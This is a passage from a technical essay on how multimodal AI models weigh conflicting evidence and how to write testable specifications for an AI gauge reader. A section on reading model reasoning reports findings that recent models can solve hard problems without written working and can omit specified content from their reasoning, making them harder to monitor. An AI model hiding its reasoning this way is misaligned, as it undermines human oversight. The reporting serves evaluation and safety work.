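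Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open models on stranger pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the strength of each prior by asking the question without the picture, and they varied the picture's clarity with blur and noise. Their model of the result is

log-odds that the image wins = a·ln τ − b·π + c,

where π is the strength of the prior and τ is clarity, equal to 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of σ pixels. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. Suppose the image would win 73% of the time when sharp. A blur of 3 pixels cuts τ to 0.1 and the log-odds by 0.71, which lowers the figure to 57%. A prior one unit stronger lowers it to 68%.

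Clarity and prior strength both had clear effects in ten of the eleven models, and the two effects added up, as in the log-odds rule of Barua and colleagues. But together they explained only 3–10% of the deviance (a measure of prediction error) on new items, so they can't predict individual answers. This is probably partly because Barua and colleagues measured the visual evidence each model got from each picture, whereas this analysis used the blur level instead, which was the same for an obvious eagle as for a tiny one.

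Three of the models Vankadaru and DuTell tested shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. When the researchers blurred the full-size pictures, clarity seemed to have almost no effect on these models (a was at most 0.07). When they blurred the pictures after shrinking them, a rose to between 0.31 and 0.33. Someone who tests a model with a fogged, high-resolution photograph of a gauge could therefore wrongly conclude that it ignores image quality, because shrinking the photograph had removed the fog.

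### Whether models fail to see or fail to report

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may not have encoded the blue, or it may have encoded it and still answered from its prior. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used 493 recoloured objects to test whether ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters represent the displayed colour internally.

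Researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the object's colour from a model's internal activity. The classifiers did well one tenth of the way through the network (an AUC above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and were almost perfect by the middle. Their confidence was about the same whether the model went on to give the right colour or the wrong one. The researchers also measured how far a model's internal state for a blue banana was from its state for a yellow one. Depending on the model, the distance when it answered correctly was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance when it answered incorrectly, so neither was consistently larger.

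This is good evidence that the colour gets into the model and that the failure happens later, when the model resolves the conflict between the image and its prior. It doesn't show that the rest of the network can use the colour as easily as a classifier trained to find it. Two of the paper's other results add less than they seem to. The gap between the two answers' final scores correlates with success across models (0.85), but the researchers counted a success when the image's answer had the higher final score, so the correlation nearly follows from the definition. They also replaced a model's internal state for the blue banana with its state for the yellow one at every position in a layer. This changed 60–84% of the answers from the image's colour to the usual one, but it amounts to showing the model the yellow banana from that layer on. The more informative result is that replacing only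 the image positions changed 51–84% of answers, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%.

Vankadaru and DuTell found that between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model, evidence from the image reaches the position where the model produces its answer. It takes the same route when the image agrees with the prior, so there is apparently no separate mechanism for handling conflicts that could be repaired.

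A better camera would do little to reduce this kind of error. Sharpening the unexpected object in a clear picture, or raising its contrast, did not make any of nine models follow the image more often. Restoring the object in a badly blurred picture raised the rate by 10 to 35 percentage points. Adjusting the models' internals has had modest success. Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the 20 components that contributed most to the answer supported by the image, which corrected 12–33% of the cases in which a model had not followed the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points with a similar method. Model size made more difference in two of the three model families tested at two sizes. InternVL2 followed the image 58% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL went from 75% in its smaller version to 96% in its larger one.

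Much less is known about recent commercial models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Vankadaru and DuTell ran part of their test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three relied on the image more often when it was clearer. They gave the image's answer in 83–91% of cases when shown only the unexpected object, and in 30–51% when shown a random part of the picture as large as that object.

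### Robots that ignore redundant instructions

A cue can also lose its influence because another cue always carried the same information in training. Xie and Alanwar tested this with two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose groups of tasks differ in how much the instruction adds to what the scene already shows. In LIBERO-Goal, a single scene allows ten tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own set of other objects, so the layout identifies the task. The researchers set up the scene for one task and gave the policy the instruction for another task possible in the same scene. In separate tests, they scrambled or deleted the instruction.

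| Policy | Completes the swapped instruction, LIBERO-Goal | Completes the swapped instruction, LIBERO-Object | Completes the scene's usual task without a readable instruction, LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% | 62–72% |

A single version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the task groups carried out 98% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and none in LIBERO-Object, so the same network relied on the instruction in one scene and ignored it in another. π0.5 gave the instruction some weight in both but was still unreliable. On 42% of the LIBERO-Object trials with a swapped instruction, it completed neither the instructed task nor the scene's usual one.

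The inverse-variance rule can't determine which policy is closer to ideal. In the LIBERO-Object training data, the layout and the instruction each identify the task without error, so both have zero variance and any split of the weight between them gives perfect results. Something other than the data, in how developers built and trained each policy, must therefore have determined its split.

Standard scores did not reveal the problem because the benchmark always pairs a layout with the same instruction as in training. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions altogether in *When Vision Overrides Language*. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.9% to 10.0% in LIBERO-Goal, but only from 98.4% to 98.2% in LIBERO-Object. A policy that ignores language can therefore score about as well in LIBERO-Object as one that follows it, just as a model that copies the log can get a perfect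 score when every entry is correct.

The researchers then wrote new instructions for familiar layouts. OpenVLA-OFT's gripper touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the object from the original training task in 83.6%. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so a lack of skill could explain failures to complete them, but not why the robot kept going to the old target. When the researchers removed the old target from one set of scenes and kept the instructions the same, three policies' average rate of touching the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

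Fang and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the policy itself unchanged. It computes one action with the instruction and another from vision alone, then exaggerates the difference:

action = vision-only action + ω × (action with instruction − vision-only action).

With ω = 1 this is the policy's normal action, and a larger ω gives the instruction more influence. With a separately trained vision-only policy, the method raised π0.5's rate of touching the right object from 30.8% to 46.3%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rate rose only from 4.7% to 11.3%, presumably because the instruction hardly changed its actions, so the method had little effect to amplify.

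### A cue that training did not teach

If a policy weighted cues only by how well they predict the task in training, it should learn to use a perfect new cue. Xie and Alanwar tested this by fine-tuning the base OpenVLA model on LIBERO-Goal twice, once with a coloured square painted in the corner of every frame from the main camera and once without. The square had a different colour for each of the ten tasks.

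The square had almost no effect. When it indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable and the square was the only cue left, the policy completed the square's task in 7–8% of trials, compared with 3–6% for the other policy.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this to modality competition. Huang, Lin and colleagues analysed this effect in *Modality Competition* (2022), using networks that process each modality separately and then add the results. Training changes such a network in proportion to its remaining error. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, both pathways get an error signal of 0.5. If the text pathway then learns quickly and raises the probability to 0.99, the signal falls to 0.01 for the image pathway too, although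 that pathway has learned nothing. Huang and colleagues proved, for a simplified network and dataset, that joint training leaves some modalities poorly learned and that random starting weights determine which ones. In an experiment with pictures and text, their jointly trained network did worse than the better of two networks trained on one modality each.

OpenVLA had already learned to connect instructions with actions before fine-tuning, so the instruction plausibly reduced the error before the square could. But the proof covers much simpler networks, and nobody ran the important control of training the policy with the square and without instructions. This kind of fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of added weights, might have failed to teach the policy to use the square even then.

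The result suggests that adding more good evidence to a model's training data is not enough to change what the model relies on. A gauge reader that already copies text well would learn little about dials from thousands of photographs with correct log entries. It needs examples in which the log is missing, wrong or about another gauge, and the right answer comes from the dial. If 98% of the entries are correct, only the other 2% do much to change a model that copies the log. The evidence for this from LIBERO is still only a correlation across three groups of tasks, because the one attempt to change the training data did not change the policy's behaviour.

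### Sound from another video

In these experiments, the conflicting inputs were about the same thing. The prompts in the marker experiment stated that the picture and the sentence described the same marker. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) distinguishes text that gives an object in the picture a different attribute from text about an object that isn't there. A log entry of 6.6 bar for a dial showing 6.2 bar is like the first kind of text, and suggests an error. An entry for a different gauge is like the second kind, and the model should leave it out of the estimate.

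The most direct tests of whether models notice the second kind use sound. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) took videos of accidents, such as falls and breaking objects, and replaced each soundtrack with one from another video. Six models had to judge whether the sound matched the video. The last column below is the average of the other two.

| Model | Correct on original sound | Correct on swapped sound | Average |
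|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 75% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 18% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 89% | 20% | 54% |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 90% | 16% | 53% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% | 15% | 52% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 96% | 5% | 50% |

A model whose answers did not depend on the soundtrack would average at most 50%, so these models barely detected the swaps. They mostly answered that the sound fitted the video. When the researchers muted the videos instead, five of the six models described sounds that matched the picture in more than 80% of the silent clips. The tests date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

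A bias towards answering "No" can make a model seem better at detecting mismatches than it is. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026) describes a test set of severe mismatches, such as a dog on screen with the sound of a car, in which the correct answer was "No" 92% of the time. Models could reach about 70% accuracy just by favouring "No". For their final evaluation, the researchers switched to a set with equal numbers of both answers.

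Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on ordinary video data mixed with clips whose sound was shifted in time. Its accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were in sync rose from 34% to 83%, with no loss on general video benchmarks. Its detection of muted or swapped sound barely improved until they added examples of those too. Unlike the tag experiment, these results show that training data can change what a model checks, though apparently only for the kinds of mismatch in the data.

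Causal inference requires an observer to notice a mismatch and also to keep the two inputs apart. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) asked separately about what was visible and what was audible in mismatched clips. A model that separated them would do as well on both questions as it does with matching clips. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15–25% on both, which suggests that each input influenced the answer about the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT remained as accurate about the picture, but their accuracy about the sound fell to 1–4%. None of these four models, which are all now old, separated the inputs properly.

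As with the blue banana, the missing information is sometimes still inside the model. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that blocking visual information in a model's deeper layers restored the model's ability to reason about sound. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a model trained to rely less on the picture when answering questions about sound. On 67 of 260 items where picture and sound conflicted, it switched from following the picture to following the sound. On another item, it described a violin melody but still answered from the picture.

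### Captions from another picture

There is less evidence about images and text. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) gave each of 1,000 images a sarcastic caption, a literal one, and one that described a different but similar-looking image. Models had to say whether each caption was sarcastic. Three of the four small models they mainly tested mostly answered "No". These models correctly rejected 96–99% of the captions from other images, but they also rejected 86–92% of the sarcastic captions, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that they were good at detecting mismatches.

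The benchmark can't show whether a model detected that a caption belonged to another picture, because "not sarcastic" is also the right answer for a literal caption. The sarcastic captions also differ in style from the others, and a classifier trained on the captions alone identified them with 99.6% accuracy. An operator can therefore learn little from these results about whether a model would detect a log entry from the wrong gauge.

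### Causal inference in AI systems

No published study appears to have fitted the common-source model of Körding and colleagues to the behaviour of an existing AI system. The closest work, *Setting up for failure* (2025), trained networks on artificial responses generated by that model, which shows what networks can learn to imitate but not what multimodal models do without such training. *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (2026) compares a speech-recognition model with people who hear one syllable while watching a face pronounce another, and notes that few researchers have made this kind of comparison.

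The existing tests of AI models don't supply the data for a fit either. The marker experiment used only two small sizes of conflict, and the swapped soundtracks were complete mismatches. A fit would need conflicts of many sizes, and separate reports about each input, to show whether one input's influence on the other fades as the gap between them grows.

Engineers can also build the calculation into a system, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization*. Their system locates sounds with microphones and a camera, and they added the calculation without retraining the audio or visual model. The system first picks out visible objects that could have made the sound, such as a person for speech. It then uses the angle between each object and the sound to calculate the probability that they have the same source. The higher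 this probability, the more weight the system gives to the direction estimated from sound and vision together, rather than from sound alone. The typical errors were 14.7° for sound and 5.5° for vision, and the prior probability of a visible source was 0.33. With these values and one candidate object, the formula gives a common source a probability of about 95% at a separation of 10°, 42% at 30° and 1% at 45°.

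The table shows the average error in degrees for four strategies, on sounds for which the camera showed at least one suitable object.

| Strategy | All sounds | Source in view | Source out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 30.4 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| Always fuse with the nearest suitable object | 61.5 | 12.7 | 89.2 |
| Fuse only within 20° | 29.6 | 26.2 | 31.0 |
| Causal inference | 29.5 | 25.4 | 31.2 |

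Forced fusion doubles the overall error, because two thirds of these sounds came from outside the camera's view and the system assigned them to unrelated objects. Causal inference avoids nearly all of that harm, but it reduces the error for visible sources by only 2.8°, compared with 15.4° for forced fusion. The fixed limit of 20° does almost as well overall as causal inference. Acerbi and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether people use a fixed limit or the full Bayesian rule. An engineer might reasonably choose the limit because it is easier to state and check.

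## Writing a grounding specification that can be tested

A grounding specification is a testable statement of which inputs an output must depend on, how strongly, and which inputs it must not depend on. "The system shall use the photograph" doesn't qualify, because it leaves open what result would break the rule. A plant operator can choose among four testable forms, from weakest to strongest: a permission list, a direction rule, a weight band and a source condition. The stronger forms exclude more bad models, but the author needs more measurements to write them.

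### Permission lists

A permission list names the inputs that must affect the answer and those that must not. For the gauge, the photograph v and its log entry t must affect it, and a neighbouring gauge's log u must not. Write D for the difference between two answer distributions defined earlier. The list then requires

D[P(· | v, t, u), P(· | v′, t, u)] ≥ δ

when the tester changes the photograph to v′, a similar condition for the log entry, and

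D[P(· | v, t, u), P(· | v, t, u′)] ≤ ε

when the tester changes the neighbour's log to u′.

The author has to supply the lists, the edits and the two thresholds. The tester makes one edit at a time, keeps everything else fixed, and runs the unedited inputs twice to see how much the answers vary without an edit.

Showing that an input has no effect takes more trials than showing that it has one. If a model gives repeatable answers and none of n edits to the input changes them, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate at which such edits change the answer is below about 3/n. To show that this rate is below 1%, the tester therefore needs about 300 edits in a row that change nothing.

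A permission list excludes a model that ignores the photograph, but hardly restricts one that gives it very little weight. Suppose the photograph has a weight of 0.1, and the tester moves the needle from 5.0 to 6.0 bar while the log stays at 5.0. The answer moves only from 5.0 to 5.1, but D is 1, its maximum, because it measures how often the answer changes, not how far.

### Direction rules

A direction rule requires a cue's weight to fall when the cue gets worse. If w(k) is the photograph's weight at degradation level k, the rule is

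w(k + 1) < w(k) for every k.

The specification's author supplies the kinds and levels of degradation, and evidence that each level makes the model's readings worse. This evidence is necessary because a model that shrinks its images may remove the blur. Barua and colleagues resized every picture to about the same number of pixels before blurring it, because their document scans had about 15 times as many pixels as their photographs. They also made the word noise cumulative, so that a word replaced at one level stayed replaced at the next.

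The test measures the weight at every level. With only two levels, a model that ignores image quality passes half the time, because random error is equally likely to put the two estimates in either order. With six levels and independent errors, all six estimates fall in the right order by chance only once in 720 tests.

A direction rule suits an author who knows that fog makes a photograph worse but can't say by how much. However, it passes a model whose weight on the photograph falls only from 0.40 to 0.39, and one that gives every slightly hazy photograph a weight of zero. The consistency score that Ma and colleagues use also counts only direction, but it partly guards against the second problem. It gives no credit when the weight of the prior exceeds 0.9, because the model's answer then hardly depends on what it was shown.

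### Weight bands

A weight band requires the observed weight w to lie within a stated distance h of the ideal weight w*:

|w − w*| ≤ h, with w* = b / (a + b).

Here a and b are the variances of the photograph and the log, as in the inverse-variance rule. The author has to supply both variances for each condition, the distance h, and a confidence level.

The author can choose h by deciding how much extra error is acceptable. The formula for V(w) given earlier implies that a wrong weight raises the expected squared error by the fraction

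(w − w*)² / [w*(1 − w*)].

Missing the ideal weight by 0.1 adds 6% to the error when the ideal weight is 0.8, and 51% when it is 0.98. A fixed band of 0.1 is therefore too loose when one cue is much better than the other. Limiting the extra error to 6% would be a better rule, and would narrow the band to about 0.035 for an ideal weight of 0.98.

The ideal weight also changes if the two cues share errors, for example because the same glare misled the camera and the operator. If c is the covariance of their errors, then

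w* = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c).

With variances of 4 and 16, a covariance of 3 raises the ideal weight of the photograph from 0.80 to 0.93. An author who assumed independence would set the target 0.13 too low, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. Ma and colleagues include the covariance in only one of their two reference averages.

A model can stay within its weight bands and still break the direction rule if the bands overlap. If fog doubles the standard deviation of the photograph's readings, the photograph's ideal weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The bands of 0.7–0.9 and 0.4–0.6 don't overlap, so a model that meets both must reduce the weight. But if light haze lowers the ideal weight only to 0.7, the bands overlap, and a model could raise the weight from 0.7 to 0.8 while meeting both.

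### Source conditions

A source condition tells the system to combine two inputs only if they concern the same thing, and otherwise to report the conflict. Let S(v, t) equal 1 if the photograph and the log entry pass the author's check for a common source, and 0 if they fail it. The rule is

- if S(v, t) = 1, give one estimate, with weights inside the band;
- if S(v, t) = 0, report both readings and give no combined estimate.

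The specification's author has to define the check that two readings belong together. For the gauge, it could require the photograph and the log entry to have the same tag number, times no more than 30 minutes apart, and readings no more than 1.3 bar apart. If the standard deviations are 0.2 bar for the photograph and 0.4 bar for the log, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 0.45 bar, so 1.3 bar is about 2.9 standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian, this limit wrongly flags nearly four genuine pairs in 1,000. The limit catches an operator's error of typing 2.6 instead of 6.2, but not an entry of 6.5 from a neighbouring gauge, which only the tag number can reveal.

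The test uses equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, and the tester reports the error rate for each separately. If the results were combined, a system that never flags anything would score 50%, like the models that accepted nearly every swapped soundtrack. The test set should include mismatched pairs whose pressures agree and matched pairs whose pressures really differ. Without them, a system could pass by comparing the pressures and ignoring the tags. The author also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each mismatch caught, and perception research can't settle that.

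### The test protocol

Barua and colleagues ran the closest published version of a weight test for AI models, testing each input alone and then both in conflict. The protocol, adapted to numerical readings, has seven steps.

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the order of the inputs and the settings. Start a new conversation for each trial. Ma and colleagues kept earlier trials and answers in view, which is useful for studying how models form expectations, but here it would let one trial influence the next.
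2. Collect photographs and log entries for which a calibrated instrument gives the true pressure. Give the model each input alone, and record its average error and how much its errors vary.
3. Correct any constant error, or exclude the cue that has it. Then calculate the ideal weight from the variances and, if the errors are related, the covariance.
4. Give the model both inputs with a small conflict between them. The easiest way is to leave the photographs alone and set the log entry 0.5 bar above the true pressure in half the trials and 0.5 bar below it in the others.
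5. Divide the difference between the two average answers by the difference between the two sets of entries, which is 1 bar. This gives the log's weight, and subtracting it from 1 gives the photograph's. Calculate a 95% interval.
6. Look at the individual answers to see whether the model is blending the two sources or copying one of them.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with a new kind of degradation, such as glare after a test with fog.

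In step 2, the tester has to score the log-only answers against the true pressure, not the log entry, because the score needs to reflect how often and how badly the operators get the entry wrong. A model can copy an entry perfectly, so scoring against the entry would show no error and give the photograph an ideal weight of zero.

For step 5, Barua and colleagues refitted their weights 2,000 times to random samples of their questions. They kept all the degraded versions of a question together, because 11 versions of one picture are not independent. The resulting intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real-world scenes, the 95% interval for the ratio of text weight to image weight was 1.31–1.52 when they fitted individual questions, and 0.99–1.19 when they fitted averages. These intervals don't overlap, so a specification should name the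 fitting method before anyone runs the test.

If the system answers in words, the tester can compare log-odds instead of averages, but log-odds are less informative about close calls. When the models in Barua and colleagues' study reasoned before choosing, their choices matched the sign of the log-odds in 82–94% of the strongest third of cases, but in only 63–69% of the weakest third.

Step 7 guards against a model that has learned to cope with only one familiar kind of damage. The weights that Barua and colleagues fitted carried over to new kinds of damage, but another model's might not.

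### The gauge test worked through

Suppose pressure is recorded in tenths of a bar, and the measurements in step 2 give variances of 4 for the photograph and 16 for the log. The ideal weight of the photograph is then 0.8. In the conflict trials, the photograph shows 50 and the log entry is 60. The answers average 56, whereas an ideal observer's would average 52. When the log entry is 40, the answers average 44. Changing the log entry by 20 therefore changes the average answer by 12, so the log's weight is 0.6 and the photograph's is 0.4.

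If the model blends the two readings with these weights, its expected squared error in normal service is

0.4² × 4 + 0.6² × 16 = 6.4,

compared with 3.2 for the ideal weights. The photograph alone would give 4, so this model would do better without the log.

But a model that copies the log on 60% of trials and reads the dial on the rest could produce the same averages, like the models that often repeated the text in the marker experiment. The copying model's expected squared error is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 16 = 11.2. The two models differ in the spread of their answers. The blending model's answers cluster around 56, while the copying model gives exactly 60 on most trials and something near 50 on the others.

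The table compares both with an ideal observer. It assumes that dial readings have a standard deviation of 2 and that the tester sets the log exactly. The last two columns give the number of trials needed for a 95% interval of ±0.1 around the estimated weight.

| What the model does | Average answer | Standard deviation of answers | Squared error in service | Trials, conflict of 10 | Trials, conflict of 5 |
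|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends with the ideal weight, 0.8 | 52 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 10 | 40 |
| Blends with a weight of 0.4 | 56 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3 | 10 |
| Copies the log on 60% of trials | 56 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 99 | 117 |

(The averages and standard deviations are for a conflict of 10.)

The number of trials comes from

n = [1.96 × s / (0.1 × d)]²,

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the size of the conflict. Splitting the trials between conflicts in both directions doesn't change the total. The tester doesn't know in advance whether the model copies, so the safe plan is to run about 120 trials, each with a different photograph.

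A conflict of 10 needs fewer trials than a conflict of 5, but it is less natural, because genuine pairs would differ by more than 10 only about 3% of the time and by more than 5 about 26% of the time. A model might reasonably take the larger gap for a typing error and discard the log, and the test would then no longer measure the weight the model uses for ordinary pairs. Rohde and colleagues advise small conflicts in experiments with people for the same reason.

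About 120 trials are enough to fail the model with a weight of 0.4, because its interval of roughly 0.3–0.5 is far below the band of 0.7–0.9. Passing a good model can take more, because the whole interval has to fit inside the band and random error usually shifts the estimate a little. With conflicts of 5, a model that blends with exactly the ideal weight needs about 135 trials for a 90% chance of passing. A model with a true weight of 0.75, which is still inside the band, needs about 380.

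These figures are calculated as if the ideal weight were known, but it is also an estimate. With 100 readings of each input alone, the ideal weight of 0.8 is uncertain by about ±0.06, and with 400 readings by about ±0.03. Occasional large typing errors would add to this uncertainty. Because of it, the single-input measurements may well take more work than the conflict trials.

Put together, a specification for the gauge could read as follows:

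> When a photograph and a log entry have the same tag number and are no more than 30 minutes and 1.3 bar apart, the photograph's weight must be within 0.1 of the ideal, with 95% confidence. When the photograph is clear and differs from the log entry by 0.5 bar, no more than 5% of answers may repeat the log entry. If the tag numbers differ, or the times or pressures are further apart than these limits, the system must report both readings and give no combined pressure. Changing a neighbouring gauge's log must change no more than 1% of answers.

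The 5% limit is meant to catch models that copy the log entry. A model that blends the evidence correctly and answers to the nearest tenth of a bar would match the log entry by chance about 1% of the time. With fogged photographs, this rises to about 9% because the ideal weight shifts towards the log and the answers vary more, so the limit applies only to clear photographs.

### Asking the model, reading its reasoning and looking inside

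Conflict tests are laborious, and the easiest alternative is to ask the model which input it used. In the experiment by Javadov and colleagues, models reported that the text alone would have been enough about twice as often as it actually was, so a self-report can't establish that a model meets the specification. But if a conflict test shows that a model's stated reliance on the log rises and falls with the measured weight, an operator could use the statements to choose readings for a person to check.

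A tester can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

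According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests covered only explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

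In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still described models' lack of control over their reasoning text as reassuring. Eight months later, Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what they write.

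The 40-minute figure matters less for a gauge than for a long calculation. A person reads a dial in seconds, so even an older model could read the dial, or copy the log, without writing out either step. A sentence such as "the needle is just past 6" is therefore weak evidence that the model used the needle.

Training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models where monitorability had fallen, and in other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But grounding concerns the link between the input and the answer. The sentence "the dial shows 6.2" in a model's reasoning perfectly predicts an answer of 6.2, even if the model took the figure from the log. A conflict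 test before and after this training would show whether the reasoning had also become a better guide to which input the model used.

Internal tracing, which follows information through the network, comes closer to the cause of an answer. Barua and colleagues cite studies that trace a model's choice between inputs to particular parts of the attention mechanism, or to directions in its internal activity that researchers can adjust. In one of these studies, when the model was about equally certain of the text's answer and the image's, the answer it favored switched from layer to layer. A tester who looked at a single layer could therefore wrongly predict which input would prevail.

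Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. And finding information inside a model doesn't establish that the answer depends on it. With the blue bananas, the models encoded the colour even when they answered "yellow". Tracing is most useful after a failed conflict test, when an engineer needs to know whether the model misread the dial or read it correctly and then discounted it. The conflict test needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works equally well on commercial systems, and it gives a weight that the specification's author can compare with the specification.

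### What published specifications require

AI companies have begun to publish model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. These documents cover instructions in much more detail than evidence. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source (OpenAI, 2025). The company's fundamental rules come first, followed by its system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. Quoted text, images and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

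Under this ranking, the model should not obey an instruction like "ignore the photograph" in the gauge's log. But the ranking doesn't specify how much the model should trust the log's 6.6 against the dial's 6.2, because neither figure is an instruction.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That could cover a false claim to have read the dial. A new subsection on context discusses conversations and memories as evidence of people's intentions and preferences, but not how to weigh two sources about a fact.

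In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A gauge test in which the dial and the log always agree has the same defect, because every strategy gives the right answer.

OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short description of what counts as compliance. Another model scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation occurs.

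This method can't test grounding as it stands. The public prompts contain only text, and OpenAI tests behaviour with images internally. More importantly, the grader is given one response to one set of inputs, but measuring dependence requires comparing responses to different inputs. OpenAI could use the same prompts to test a permission list by running each one twice with one piece of evidence changed and having the grader compare the answers. Testing a weight band would need far more data. The evaluation has fewer than three prompts for each part of the Model Spec, compared with more than 100 trials for a single gauge in one kind of light.

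Governments ask for little more. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, reports that US guidance on buying language models gives actions that affect the "factuality and grounding of LLM outputs" as an example of what agencies may ask vendors about, but doesn't set this as a standard that models have to meet. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit their model specifications to the AI Office. Chan thinks they probably have to document adherence only for behaviours related to systemic risks, and a gauge reader copying its log is unlikely to count as such a behaviour.

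Chan proposes that developers report an evaluation for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why there isn't one, and also publish results from real use and accounts of serious violations. He warns that a figure such as 95% adherence may be hard to interpret. A weight is easier to interpret because the specification's author can convert it into expected error, as with the 6.4 and 3.2 above. Chan also warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer rules. This applies to grounding too, since a company that expects to miss a weight band can publish a permission list instead.

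He also suggests that businesses that build on or deploy a model may be better placed than its developer to specify its behaviour in their own field. This is almost certainly true for the gauge, because the ideal weight depends on how often the plant's operators mistype the log and how often its lenses fog up, and the model's developer knows neither.

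## Whether the human models justify such a specification

Research on people gives the plant operator a formula for the ideal weight and a way to measure the actual one. Whether the operator should hold an AI system to that formula is a further question. The case for doing so rests on six premises:

1. The right use of evidence is the one that minimises error.
2. A model's errors with each input alone show how reliable that input is.
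3. The errors in different inputs are independent.
4. Errors happen by accident, and nobody chooses them.
5. Small planted conflicts reveal how the model treats ordinary inputs.
6. A rule for sizes and positions also works for meanings.

A gauge reader could easily meet cases in which one of these is false. Adding clauses to the specification can close most of the gaps, but some need information that perception research can't supply.

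### Orders about evidence

Suppose an inspector tells the system to use only the photograph. If the variances are 4 for the photograph and 16 for the log (in squared tenths of a bar), the expected squared error is 3.2 with both inputs and 4 with the photograph alone. Following this instruction raises the error by a quarter, so a system that only minimised error would ignore it.

The inspector may have a good reason for the order, such as checking the log. If the needle is at 6.2 bar and the log entry is 6.6, the ideal combined reading is 6.28. The log entry differs from the needle by 0.4 bar but from the combined reading by only 0.32. The combined reading is the better estimate of the pressure, but it is a worse check on the log because it makes every logging error look a fifth smaller.

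A defender of the premise could reply that the system should minimise whatever kind of error matters to the user. Landy and colleagues define optimal behaviour relative to a loss function, a measure of how bad each outcome would be. They describe someone judging the distance to a steep drop. To toss a ball as close to the edge as possible, that person needs only the most likely distance. To walk towards the edge blindfolded, the person also has to consider how uncertain the estimate is. An operator who fears a burst pipe might likewise act on the upper end of the plausible range. But this changes only how the operator uses the combined estimate, whereas the inspector's order changes the weights used to compute it.

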